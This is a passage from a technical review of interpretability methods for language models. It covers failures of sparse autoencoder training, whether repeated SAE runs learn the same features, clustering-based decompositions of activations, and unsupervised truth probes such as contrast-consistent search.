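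A second experiment used five clusters that filled between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its dimension, so no small $k$ worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted the number of active latents to the cluster. The researchers also designed an SAE that activates latents according to their distance from the activation, and its best latents detected both the separable and the inseparable cluster perfectly. This SAE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates the concepts. All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, so they are weaker evidence about features that combine freely. Still, Hindupur and colleagues note that even concepts with their own directions may not be linearly separable.

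### Training that stops short

The remaining failure occurs when a better solution exists and training does not reach it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent responds equally to both features, and its contribution to the reconstruction is always $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second is dead, meaning that it never activates. Each feature has a squared error of

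$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12$$

so the total loss is 1 when both have weight 1. Giving each feature its own latent would reduce the loss to zero.

Training can still get stuck here. With this encoder, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is the best reconstruction because it is the mean of the two features. With this dictionary, no change to the first latent's response lowers the error. A small change to the second latent has no effect, because the first still has the larger value and stays active. This solution has a higher loss than the true dictionary, unlike the perpendicular axes, which also reach zero loss. A different starting point could avoid it.

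Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions are common, in the sense that one exists for every way of assigning each feature to one latent, provided that an encoder can produce the assignment and at least one latent serves several features. Each of these solutions is a partial minimum with a positive loss. "Partial" means that changing only the encoder, while keeping the same assignment, or only the dictionary cannot reduce the loss. Changing both together might, so the theorem does not prove that training would stop at every one of these points.

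They argue that absorption can also arise in this way, because an encoder that groups several specific concepts under one latent can also split one of them off. *A is for Absorption* instead explains that the sparsity penalty makes absorption the better solution. Better optimisation could remove absorption if it were only a partial minimum, but the calculation with two features shows that it cannot always do so.

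An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives some evidence of incomplete SAE training on a real model. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the model's activations and periodically reset dead latents so that they could become active again. This lowered the final loss, so the SAE trained without resets had not reached the best solution. The lower loss does not establish that the additional active latents matched true features.

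Synthetic experiments often show that SAEs recover features poorly without showing why. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on sums of 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about four to eight features active on average, depending on the setting. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no SAE recovered all 256 features. Even in the best setting, only 3.6 per cent of the features had their own learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common procedure recovered every feature either, although a third of them had too few latents to do so.

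Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity between a feature and its closest atom only from 0.727 to 0.729. This suggests that the problem was not stopping too early, though training may still have reached a partial minimum. The false dictionary might also achieve a lower loss than the true one because the encoder has only one pass. Plascencia leaves the cause open, and determining it would require knowing the lowest loss the true dictionary could achieve with such an encoder. The codes were also far from sparse, with an average of about 75 to 120 latents active at once in a layer with only 64 dimensions.

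*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents. The data contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active. Three SAE designs explained between 67 and 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one version of the data, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, so the activations in that version contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs failed because of their objectives, encoders or training.

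## Do repeated runs find the same features?

Several groups have measured the run-to-run stability of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real language models. Their estimates of the agreement between dictionaries range from under a third to over four fifths, partly because the groups measure agreement differently.

### How to compare two dictionaries

Atoms come in no fixed order, so a comparison has to start by pairing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the atoms up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching. If both dictionaries have $K$ atoms of length one, $d_1, \dots, d_K$ and $d'_1, \dots, d'_K$, the algorithm finds the reordering $\pi$ that solves

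$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. Paulo and Belrose repeat the matching for the encoder vectors, the rows of $W$ that determine what each latent responds to. They call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster rule, which counts an atom as recurring in another dictionary if any atom there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. Several atoms can then have the same partner, but in the paper's data the two rules selected nearly the same features. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) matches atoms one-to-one without a threshold and reports the mean cosine of the matched atoms, ignoring sign. This mean can't be compared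 directly with the share of features that recur. If half the pairs are identical and the other half have a cosine of 0.6, the mean is 0.8 but only half the features pass the 0.7 threshold.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 is also an angle of 46 degrees, so two atoms that match by this rule can represent different features. In the colour-and-shape network with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the factored atom for colour, $(1, 0)$, has a cosine of 0.89 with the composed atom $(2, 1)$. The best match for the factored shape atom has a cosine of only 0.45. By the 0.7 rule, the factored and composed dictionaries share one feature out of two, although no composed atom represents colour alone.

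### Matching atoms with different codes

Two latents can have the same atom and still activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, derives how much this matters. A latent with code $z(x)$ and atom $d$ contributes $z(x)\,d$ to the reconstruction of $x$. If its partner contributes $z'(x)\,d'$, the squared difference between the contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

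$$\frac{\sum_x \lVert z(x)\,d - z'(x)\,d' \rVert^2}{\sum_x z(x)^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients over all inputs, and $r$ is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. A partner that never activates has $r = 0$ and an error of 1. A partner with an identical atom is no better if $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, since its error is also 1. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. At the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents activate in perfect proportion.

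Li tested whether matched latents from different seeds have similar effects on the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from every activation in a layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same for the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of 2,560 matched pairs passed. Among pairs whose atoms and encoder vectors both had cosines above 0.7, between 11 and 41 per cent failed. As a check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled its encoder vectors but left the atoms unchanged. Every pair then had an atom cosine of exactly 1, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

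These SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the formula does carry over, and it implies that comparing atoms alone can overstate how much two SAEs agree.

### A third of the features or four fifths

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. The cosine similarities between matched latents formed two peaks, one at high values and one at low values, so the exact threshold for counting a latent as shared matters less. On Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times as large, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

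They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35 per cent of the latents in each SAE had no counterpart in the other eight, so roughly 100,000 latents appeared only once. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

Paulo and Belrose call latents without a counterpart orphans, and many of these look meaningful. They had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent activates. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, which scored 0.91 out of 1, responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Its closest match in the other run responded mainly to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who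 trained only that other SAE would have had no latent for the pattern in legal and formal text.

Song and colleagues argue that this picture is too pessimistic. They trained several kinds of SAE three times each, also on Pythia-160M. For the TopK SAEs, latents matched between runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.79 on the larger Gemma-2-2B. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

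| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Pythia-160M, output of a feedforward block | Pythia-160M, residual stream | GPT-2, residual stream |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Measure | Share of latents with atom and encoder cosines of at least 0.7 | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Mean share of other runs that contain an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 |
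| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 | About 75% |

Each block of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The measure explains some, but probably not all, of the gap between 42 per cent and 0.82. The distribution of cosines that Song and colleagues report implies that about 54 to 83 per cent of their pairs had a cosine above 0.7.

Dictionary size is another likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as either the number of latents or the number of active latents $k$ grows. Song and colleagues used half as many latents. They also tried several settings for each kind of SAE and reported the highest agreement, which for TopK on Pythia-160M came at $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried. Their 0.82 is therefore closer to what a well-chosen setup can achieve than to what a typical SAE achieves.

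More training data also increases agreement, long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. With five million activations, one kind of SAE came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction but shared only 2 per cent of its latents with it. With 50 million, it shared 29 per cent. Matching latents by their atoms and by their encoder vectors gave the same partner far more often, for 67 and 83 per cent of latents, but that partner can be a poor match. In one example, a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

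The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with a mean cosine of only 0.47 for ReLU. Latents that rarely or never activate may explain the conflict. They receive little training, so their atoms stay near their random starting directions and match at about chance level. If half of an SAE's latents were like this and the others matched at 0.8, the mean would be close to 0.47. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more of these latents and that these latents lowered the score, but the exact proportion is unclear. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* addresses the problem by excluding latents whose atom and encoder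 vector have a cosine of 0.1 or less.

 The 2026 paper reports that its results hardly depend on this cutoff, because the cosines fall into two well-separated groups.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run with the same settings agreed, researchers would still have to choose the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some size gives the right dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Comparisons between seeds test only uniqueness, so they tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 activations.

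Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. With SAEs of 1,536 and 768 latents, adding a latent from the larger SAE tended to reduce the error if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller one, because it supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. One such latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its atom. Adding latents above the threshold tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice, so these latents had to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

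Some of the apparently new latents could be orphans that another seed of the smaller SAE would have found. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier measurements in which small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their latents across seeds, so this is unlikely to explain most of the new latents.

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 atoms of its own and represents each atom of the first SAE as a sum of about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that include science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size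 to the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that large SAEs combine features that smaller ones keep separate, as sparse coding did with colour and shape.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the atoms. Splitting an atom successfully also does not show which units are basic. In the colour-and-shape network, the composed atom $(2, 1)$ is a sum of the factored atoms, but the factored atom for colour is also a sum of composed atoms, since $(2, 1) + (2, -1) = (4, 0)$. The evidence against a canonical size is therefore stronger than the evidence that the smaller parts are the network's own features.

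### Unstable latents in a recurring subspace

A latent that fails to recur might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something that every run represents. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a matching latent. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of them, but most latents were far from this mean. They classed about 52 per cent of the latents as stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent as unstable, meaning that they recurred in at most 5 per cent.

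The unstable latents contributed little. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents. To offset this difference, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the stable latents still caused a much larger loss of explained variance and did more damage to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

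The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", and stable ones to constructions such as "no longer". Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the groups with 88 per cent accuracy. Song and colleagues likewise found that rare latents agree less across runs. In their TopK SAEs, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

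The unstable atoms of different runs occupied much the same space, although the individual atoms did not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of this space by effective rank, which counts the dimensions that a set of directions fills and gives less weight to those it barely uses. Unstable atoms filled 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions, and stable atoms filled about 80 per cent. The main axes of one run's unstable atoms also accounted for the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as those runs' own axes did. This suggests that different runs divide up the same region in different ways. But the region is large, at about 60 per cent of the dimensions, so this result can't be used to work out which atoms in one run cover the same part of it as which atoms in another.

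A synthetic test shows how such a pattern could arise. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. They built each activation by adding eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features on nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. Because those 20 features lie in one plane, the dictionary has a spark of at most 3, far below what the uniqueness theorems require.

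Free choice of axes within the plane may not be the whole explanation. An atom in the plane matches every direction within 46 degrees on either side, about a quarter of the circle, so four evenly spaced atoms would match every direction. A recurrence rate of 25 per cent suggests that the SAEs placed very few atoms in the plane or tilted them out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the test shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent in a real model.

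### Concepts that need more than one direction

Language models may contain many regions that allow several equally good descriptions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values lie on a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B they found such shapes for days of the week, colours, years and temperatures. Moving an activation from the "Wednesday" region towards the "Thursday" region changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does. They generalise the sum of feature directions to

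$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts present, $m_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that value on the concept's manifold. An ordinary feature direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A few atoms can span the space that contains it and stay active for all its values. Or each atom can cover one stretch of the manifold, like the evenly spaced atoms on a circle in the earlier example. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B mix the two. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents overlapped. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, activating on every tenth year, and others responded to the decade.

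Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries differ between runs because many sets of atoms can represent the same manifold equally well. Their experiments test how SAEs represent manifolds, not how often latents recur, so this still needs a direct test. Whether atoms match should depend heavily on the number of dimensions. If two runs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced atoms, 51 degrees apart, every atom in the second run lies within 26 degrees of one in the first, a cosine of at least 0.90. Every latent would count as recurring, even if the second run's atoms fell exactly between the first run's. In ten dimensions, an atom matches less than one per cent of all directions at a cosine threshold of 0.7, so two runs could easily cover the same concept with atoms that do not match.

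Comparing groups of latents may therefore be more informative than comparing single atoms. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether they activate together more or less often than their individual frequencies and their links with other latents would predict. On three known manifolds, this method separated the right groups of latents, while the cosines between atoms did not.

### What instability and stability show

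If two dictionaries disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they haven't necessarily both missed the features. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The learned directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features they were matched to, but the mean between runs was only 0.77. Every run found the true features, but the surplus latents differed between runs. Instability also doesn't show that the network lacks definite features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly uses". This conclusion about SAEs is sound, but it leaves open whether such a list exists.

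Stability across runs is evidence that a latent is not an accident of the random seed. Checking stability can also catch failures that plausible descriptions obscure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but the descriptions of the latents could still score well.

But comparing seeds cannot detect an error that every run makes. The runs share an objective, a type of encoder and usually the same data in the same order. In the hedging example with one latent and two correlated features, every successful run would return the same wrong atom. K-means can also be stable but wrong. Separate SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that this was true of every SAE in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that it explains much of the agreement other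 researchers had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

Choosing settings for their stability can make it more likely that runs share the same error. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 12 to 5 per cent as the number of active latents fell from 80 to 32. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too few active latents make an SAE mix correlated features. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean the runs have consistently found an incomplete set of features. SAEs redesigned to agree more often may also share errors across runs.

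## What do methods that cluster activations find?

Clustering assumes less about activations than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. It assumes that nearby activations have something in common, but not that each one is a sum of a few feature directions. It also takes little compute, and the clusters are often easy to name. But with every method, researchers must choose a measure of distance, the number or size of clusters, a starting point, and whether to subtract the average activation first. The clusters depend on these choices, and they tend to reflect the properties that affect the activations most.

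### How well k-means reconstructs activations

K-means can help check whether an SAE's good reconstruction shows that activations are sparse sums of directions, because k-means rebuilds each activation from a single centroid. On Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centroids explains 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. SAEs with the same numbers of latents often explain more than 90 per cent, but they combine many latents for each activation. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 centroids explains about 87 per cent, and an SAE with 32 active latents explains about 95 per cent. On a logarithmic plot of the Pythia results, k-means and the SAEs lie roughly on one line.

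These figures are not evidence for either view of how networks store features. Suppose one direction accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and the activations are spread evenly along it. Ten centroids on that line would explain 99 per cent of its variance, or about 79 per cent of the total, even though the data contain no clusters. If the activations instead formed 16,000 tight clusters, an SAE could give each cluster its own latent and fit the data almost perfectly, even though no activation was a sum of features. A preliminary, unchecked run of k-means on random data also gave percentages in the same range.

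### Recursive k-means

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, examined what the clusters contain, using nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, one for each token in 50,000 documents. The procedure subtracted the mean activation and scaled each result to length one, so that distance depended only on the angle between activations. It then ran k-means with $k = 64$ on a sample of one million activations and split every cluster in two, five times, to reach 2,048 clusters.

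Many of the first 64 clusters have an obvious theme, such as adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns splits into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits make less sense. When the cluster of verbs divides, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appear on both sides. At the finest level, the word "in" has several clusters, including separate ones for its use after a verb, in medical contexts and at the start of a sentence.

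To measure how coherent the clusters are, the experiment used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. In each trial the judge compared two sets of 20 short excerpts. One set contained the excerpts closest to a single centroid, and the other was a decoy with one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. The judge picked out the real cluster about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for an SAE with 65,536 latents. Accuracy was already almost perfect with 64 clusters.

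Unequal sampling may explain the gap, as the experiment's author acknowledges. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate excerpts, so the 20 closest to its centroid were the top 0.01 per cent. Each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 strongest excerpts were about half of them and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. The test also doesn't check the boundaries between clusters, because it uses only excerpts near the centroid, and the 20 nearest neighbours of almost any activation would probably have something in common.

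The experiment also replaced single activations with centroids. One cluster contains the token "org" from Java import statements. When its centroid replaced the last activation of a prompt ending in "import java", the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". A centroid for sentence-final full stops, placed in the middle of a sentence, made the model begin a new one. These examples show that the model can use a centroid much as it uses a real activation. But centroids from a different clustering would also be close to real activations, and they might work just as well.

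### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means requires the number of clusters in advance. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sets a distance instead. The method first estimates a centre $\mu$ from a sample of activations and converts every activation $a$ to a direction from that centre:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert}$$

Subtracting the centre matters because a language model's activations share a large offset. For example, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting $(10, 0)$ from both makes them point in opposite directions.

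The method then goes through the activations once. If an activation lies within a threshold distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move, because Rumbelow found that moving averages often drifted towards the overall mean and produced huge regions that absorbed most of the data. The method stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new region. This is a form of leader clustering, a technique from the 1970s.

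The threshold is a chosen percentile $p$ of the distances between pairs of sampled activations. The number of regions therefore comes from the data, as Rumbelow points out, but it also depends heavily on $p$. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the tenth percentile gives 203 regions and the first percentile gives 20,295. The user still has to make a choice, of $p$ rather than $k$, as Kleinberg's impossibility theorem would suggest.

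The order of the data also affects the result. For example, suppose three activations lie at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and the threshold is 25 degrees. If the one at 20 degrees comes first, the other two join it in a single region. If the one at 0 degrees comes first, the one at 20 degrees joins it, but the one at 40 degrees may start a second region.

Rumbelow measured this effect by building dictionaries of regions from the same data in five different orders. After one-to-one matching, the means of corresponding regions had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.70 to 0.73, depending on the threshold. A score computed from a single run predicts which regions will recur:

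$$D_i = \log_{10}\big(|C_i|\, c_i^2\big)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of activations in region $i$, and $c_i$ is the length of the average of their directions, which is 1 if they all point the same way. The mean of a large, tight region changes little from run to run. The rank correlation between the score and measured stability was about 0.68. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest scores and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. Researchers can use the score to discard unstable regions without a second run, but a high score is no better evidence of a real feature than stability is for k-means or an SAE.

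In the colour-and-shape network with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the activations for a red square and a red circle are 53 degrees apart, while those for a red square and a blue square are 127 degrees apart. A threshold below 53 degrees gives each of the four kinds of picture its own region, and a threshold between 53 and 127 degrees gives one region for each colour. No threshold gives one region for squares and another for circles.

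Rumbelow ran a similar test on Gemma-2-2B with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", with one colour in brackets and a different one last. A coarse threshold gave three regions, which matched the final colour exactly. A finer one gave seven regions, which almost perfectly separated the six ordered pairs of colours, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99. This index is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. No threshold produced regions for the bracketed colour alone. That colour still affected the activations, because with three regions, the second-nearest region to each activation was always the one for its bracketed colour.

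According to Rumbelow, two activations are close together when they share their most heavily weighted features. Coarse regions therefore group activations by their strongest feature, and finer regions subdivide those groups by weaker features, which multiplies the number of regions. A feature that is always weaker than others in the same activation never gets its own region covering all its occurrences.

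### Mixtures of factor analysers

A cluster's centroid leaves out all the variation within the cluster. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model some of this variation with a mixture of factor analysers. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ contains $R$ directions of variation, $z$ is a list of $R$ independent Gaussian coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each coordinate. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with $R = 10$.

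The directions within a region are not identifiable. The coefficients are independent Gaussians, as in ordinary factor analysis, so the directions in $W_k Q$ fit the data as well as those in $W_k$ for any rotation $Q$. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole subspace as meaningful, rather than its axes, but they also interpret single axes. In a region for fiction and television genres, one axis promotes words such as "fantasy" and "tale", a second "sitcom" and "television", and a third "detective" and "espionage". These themes may be real, but a rotated set of axes would divide them differently.

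The starting point also affects the regions. Starting from k-means centroids gave a better fit than starting from randomly chosen activations or random numbers. The centres also ended up in different arrangements. After training, the average distance between them was 108 when starting from k-means centroids, 144 when starting from randomly chosen activations and 72 when starting from random numbers.

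| Method | Distance | Centring | Resolution | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive k-means | Angle | Subtracts the overall mean | 64 clusters, then repeated halving | Initial centroids, and earlier splits that later ones cannot undo |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Angle | Subtracts an estimated centre | Percentile of pairwise distances | Order of the data |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Probability under each region's Gaussian | Each region has its own centre | Number of regions and of directions in each | K-means centroids |

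Different algorithms can find different groups in the same data. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) grouped prompts by their SAE codes. A method that links each prompt to its nearest neighbours recovered the prompts' languages more reliably than standard clustering methods.

Shafran and colleagues report that the parts of their decomposition are much easier to interpret than SAE latents. They broke 50 activations into parts with each method and calculated what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs, but the criteria for interpretability differed. A language model judged whether each SAE latent's published description fitted the text. For variation within a region, students judged whether an activation shared a theme with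 its neighbours that was weak or absent among distant members of the region. The students' criterion resembles the decoy test for recursive k-means and may be easier to pass. The mixture also has only two parts to interpret for each activation, the centre and the offset from it.

The methods' ranking by reconstruction error depended on the layer. SAEs had lower error than the mixtures in most comparisons, but on layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, even k-means had less than a third of the SAE's error.

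A benchmark of causal variables tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a certain piece of information, so that replacing that part changes the model's answer in the intended way. On Gemma-2-2B, the region centres alone scored 86, 59 and 64 per cent on tasks about a city's continent, country and language, about the same as the full mixtures. On a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the centres alone scored 39 per cent and the full mixture scored 80 per cent. The model represents this position mostly as variation within regions, which a method that keeps only the centres would miss.

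### The search for a truth direction

Researchers had already met the same problem when they tried to find out, without labels, whether a language model represents a statement as true. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, comes from Burns and colleagues. It turns each question into a contrast pair, one version that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the activations $x^+$ and $x^-$. It then trains a probe $p$, which converts an activation into a probability, by minimising the average of

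$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one, as they should if exactly one of the answers is true. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both equal one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy these conditions without tracking truth. If $h$ is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains a certain word, with a value of 1 or 0, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. These probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Because the loss cannot be negative, this probe is optimal whatever $h$ is.

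The theorem does not determine which property a trained probe will find, because a real probe is a simple function of the activations and can't compute every $h$. Farquhar and colleagues tested which properties unsupervised methods find in practice. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to each film review. Several methods, including k-means with two clusters, tended to separate the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive.

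A simple model shows how this can happen even though both members of a pair contain the same extra word. Let $e$ be $+1$ in the version that calls the review positive and $-1$ in the version that calls it negative. Let $t$ be $+1$ if the review really is positive and $-1$ if it isn't, and let $g$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the extra word. Suppose that the activation is

$$x = e\,u + g\,v + e t\,w_T + e g\,w_G$$

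The product $et$ is $+1$ when the statement is true. The last term is present if the network represents the extra word a little differently in the two versions. The methods subtract the average of all "yes" activations from each $x^+$ and the average of all "no" activations from each $x^-$, which removes $u$. The difference between the two members of a pair is then

$$2t\,w_T + 2g\,w_G$$

If $w_T$ and $w_G$ are perpendicular, these differences have the same form as the colour-and-shape data. K-means with two clusters separates true from false if $w_T$ is longer, and separates the two extra words if $w_G$ is longer. Farquhar and colleagues likewise conclude that unsupervised methods seem to find whichever feature of the activations is most prominent.

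*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes averaging the two activations in each pair and clustering the averages. Before training the probe, the method normalises the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each cluster, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the model above, averaging the pair cancels every term that contains $e$ and leaves $g\,v$, so the clusters correspond to the two extra words. Within the cluster with $g = 1$, the mean of the "yes" activations is $u + v + w_G$ if positive and negative reviews are equally common. Subtracting this mean leaves $t\,w_T$, which does not depend on the extra word.

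Whether the remedy works depends on what the clusters capture. If one cluster contained only positive reviews, $t$ would be constant within it, and subtracting the cluster's mean would also remove the truth signal. A distracting property that affects only the contrast between "yes" and "no" does not change the averages, so the clusters cannot reveal it. One such property may be whether a character the model is simulating would agree with the statement. Farquhar and colleagues expected future unsupervised methods to still have difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's.

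### Adding information about the network's computation

Later methods combine clustering with information about how the network uses its activations. In vision networks, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, cluster the activations of image patches by direction. Cluster $i$ is a linear detector

$$y_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x - b_i)$$

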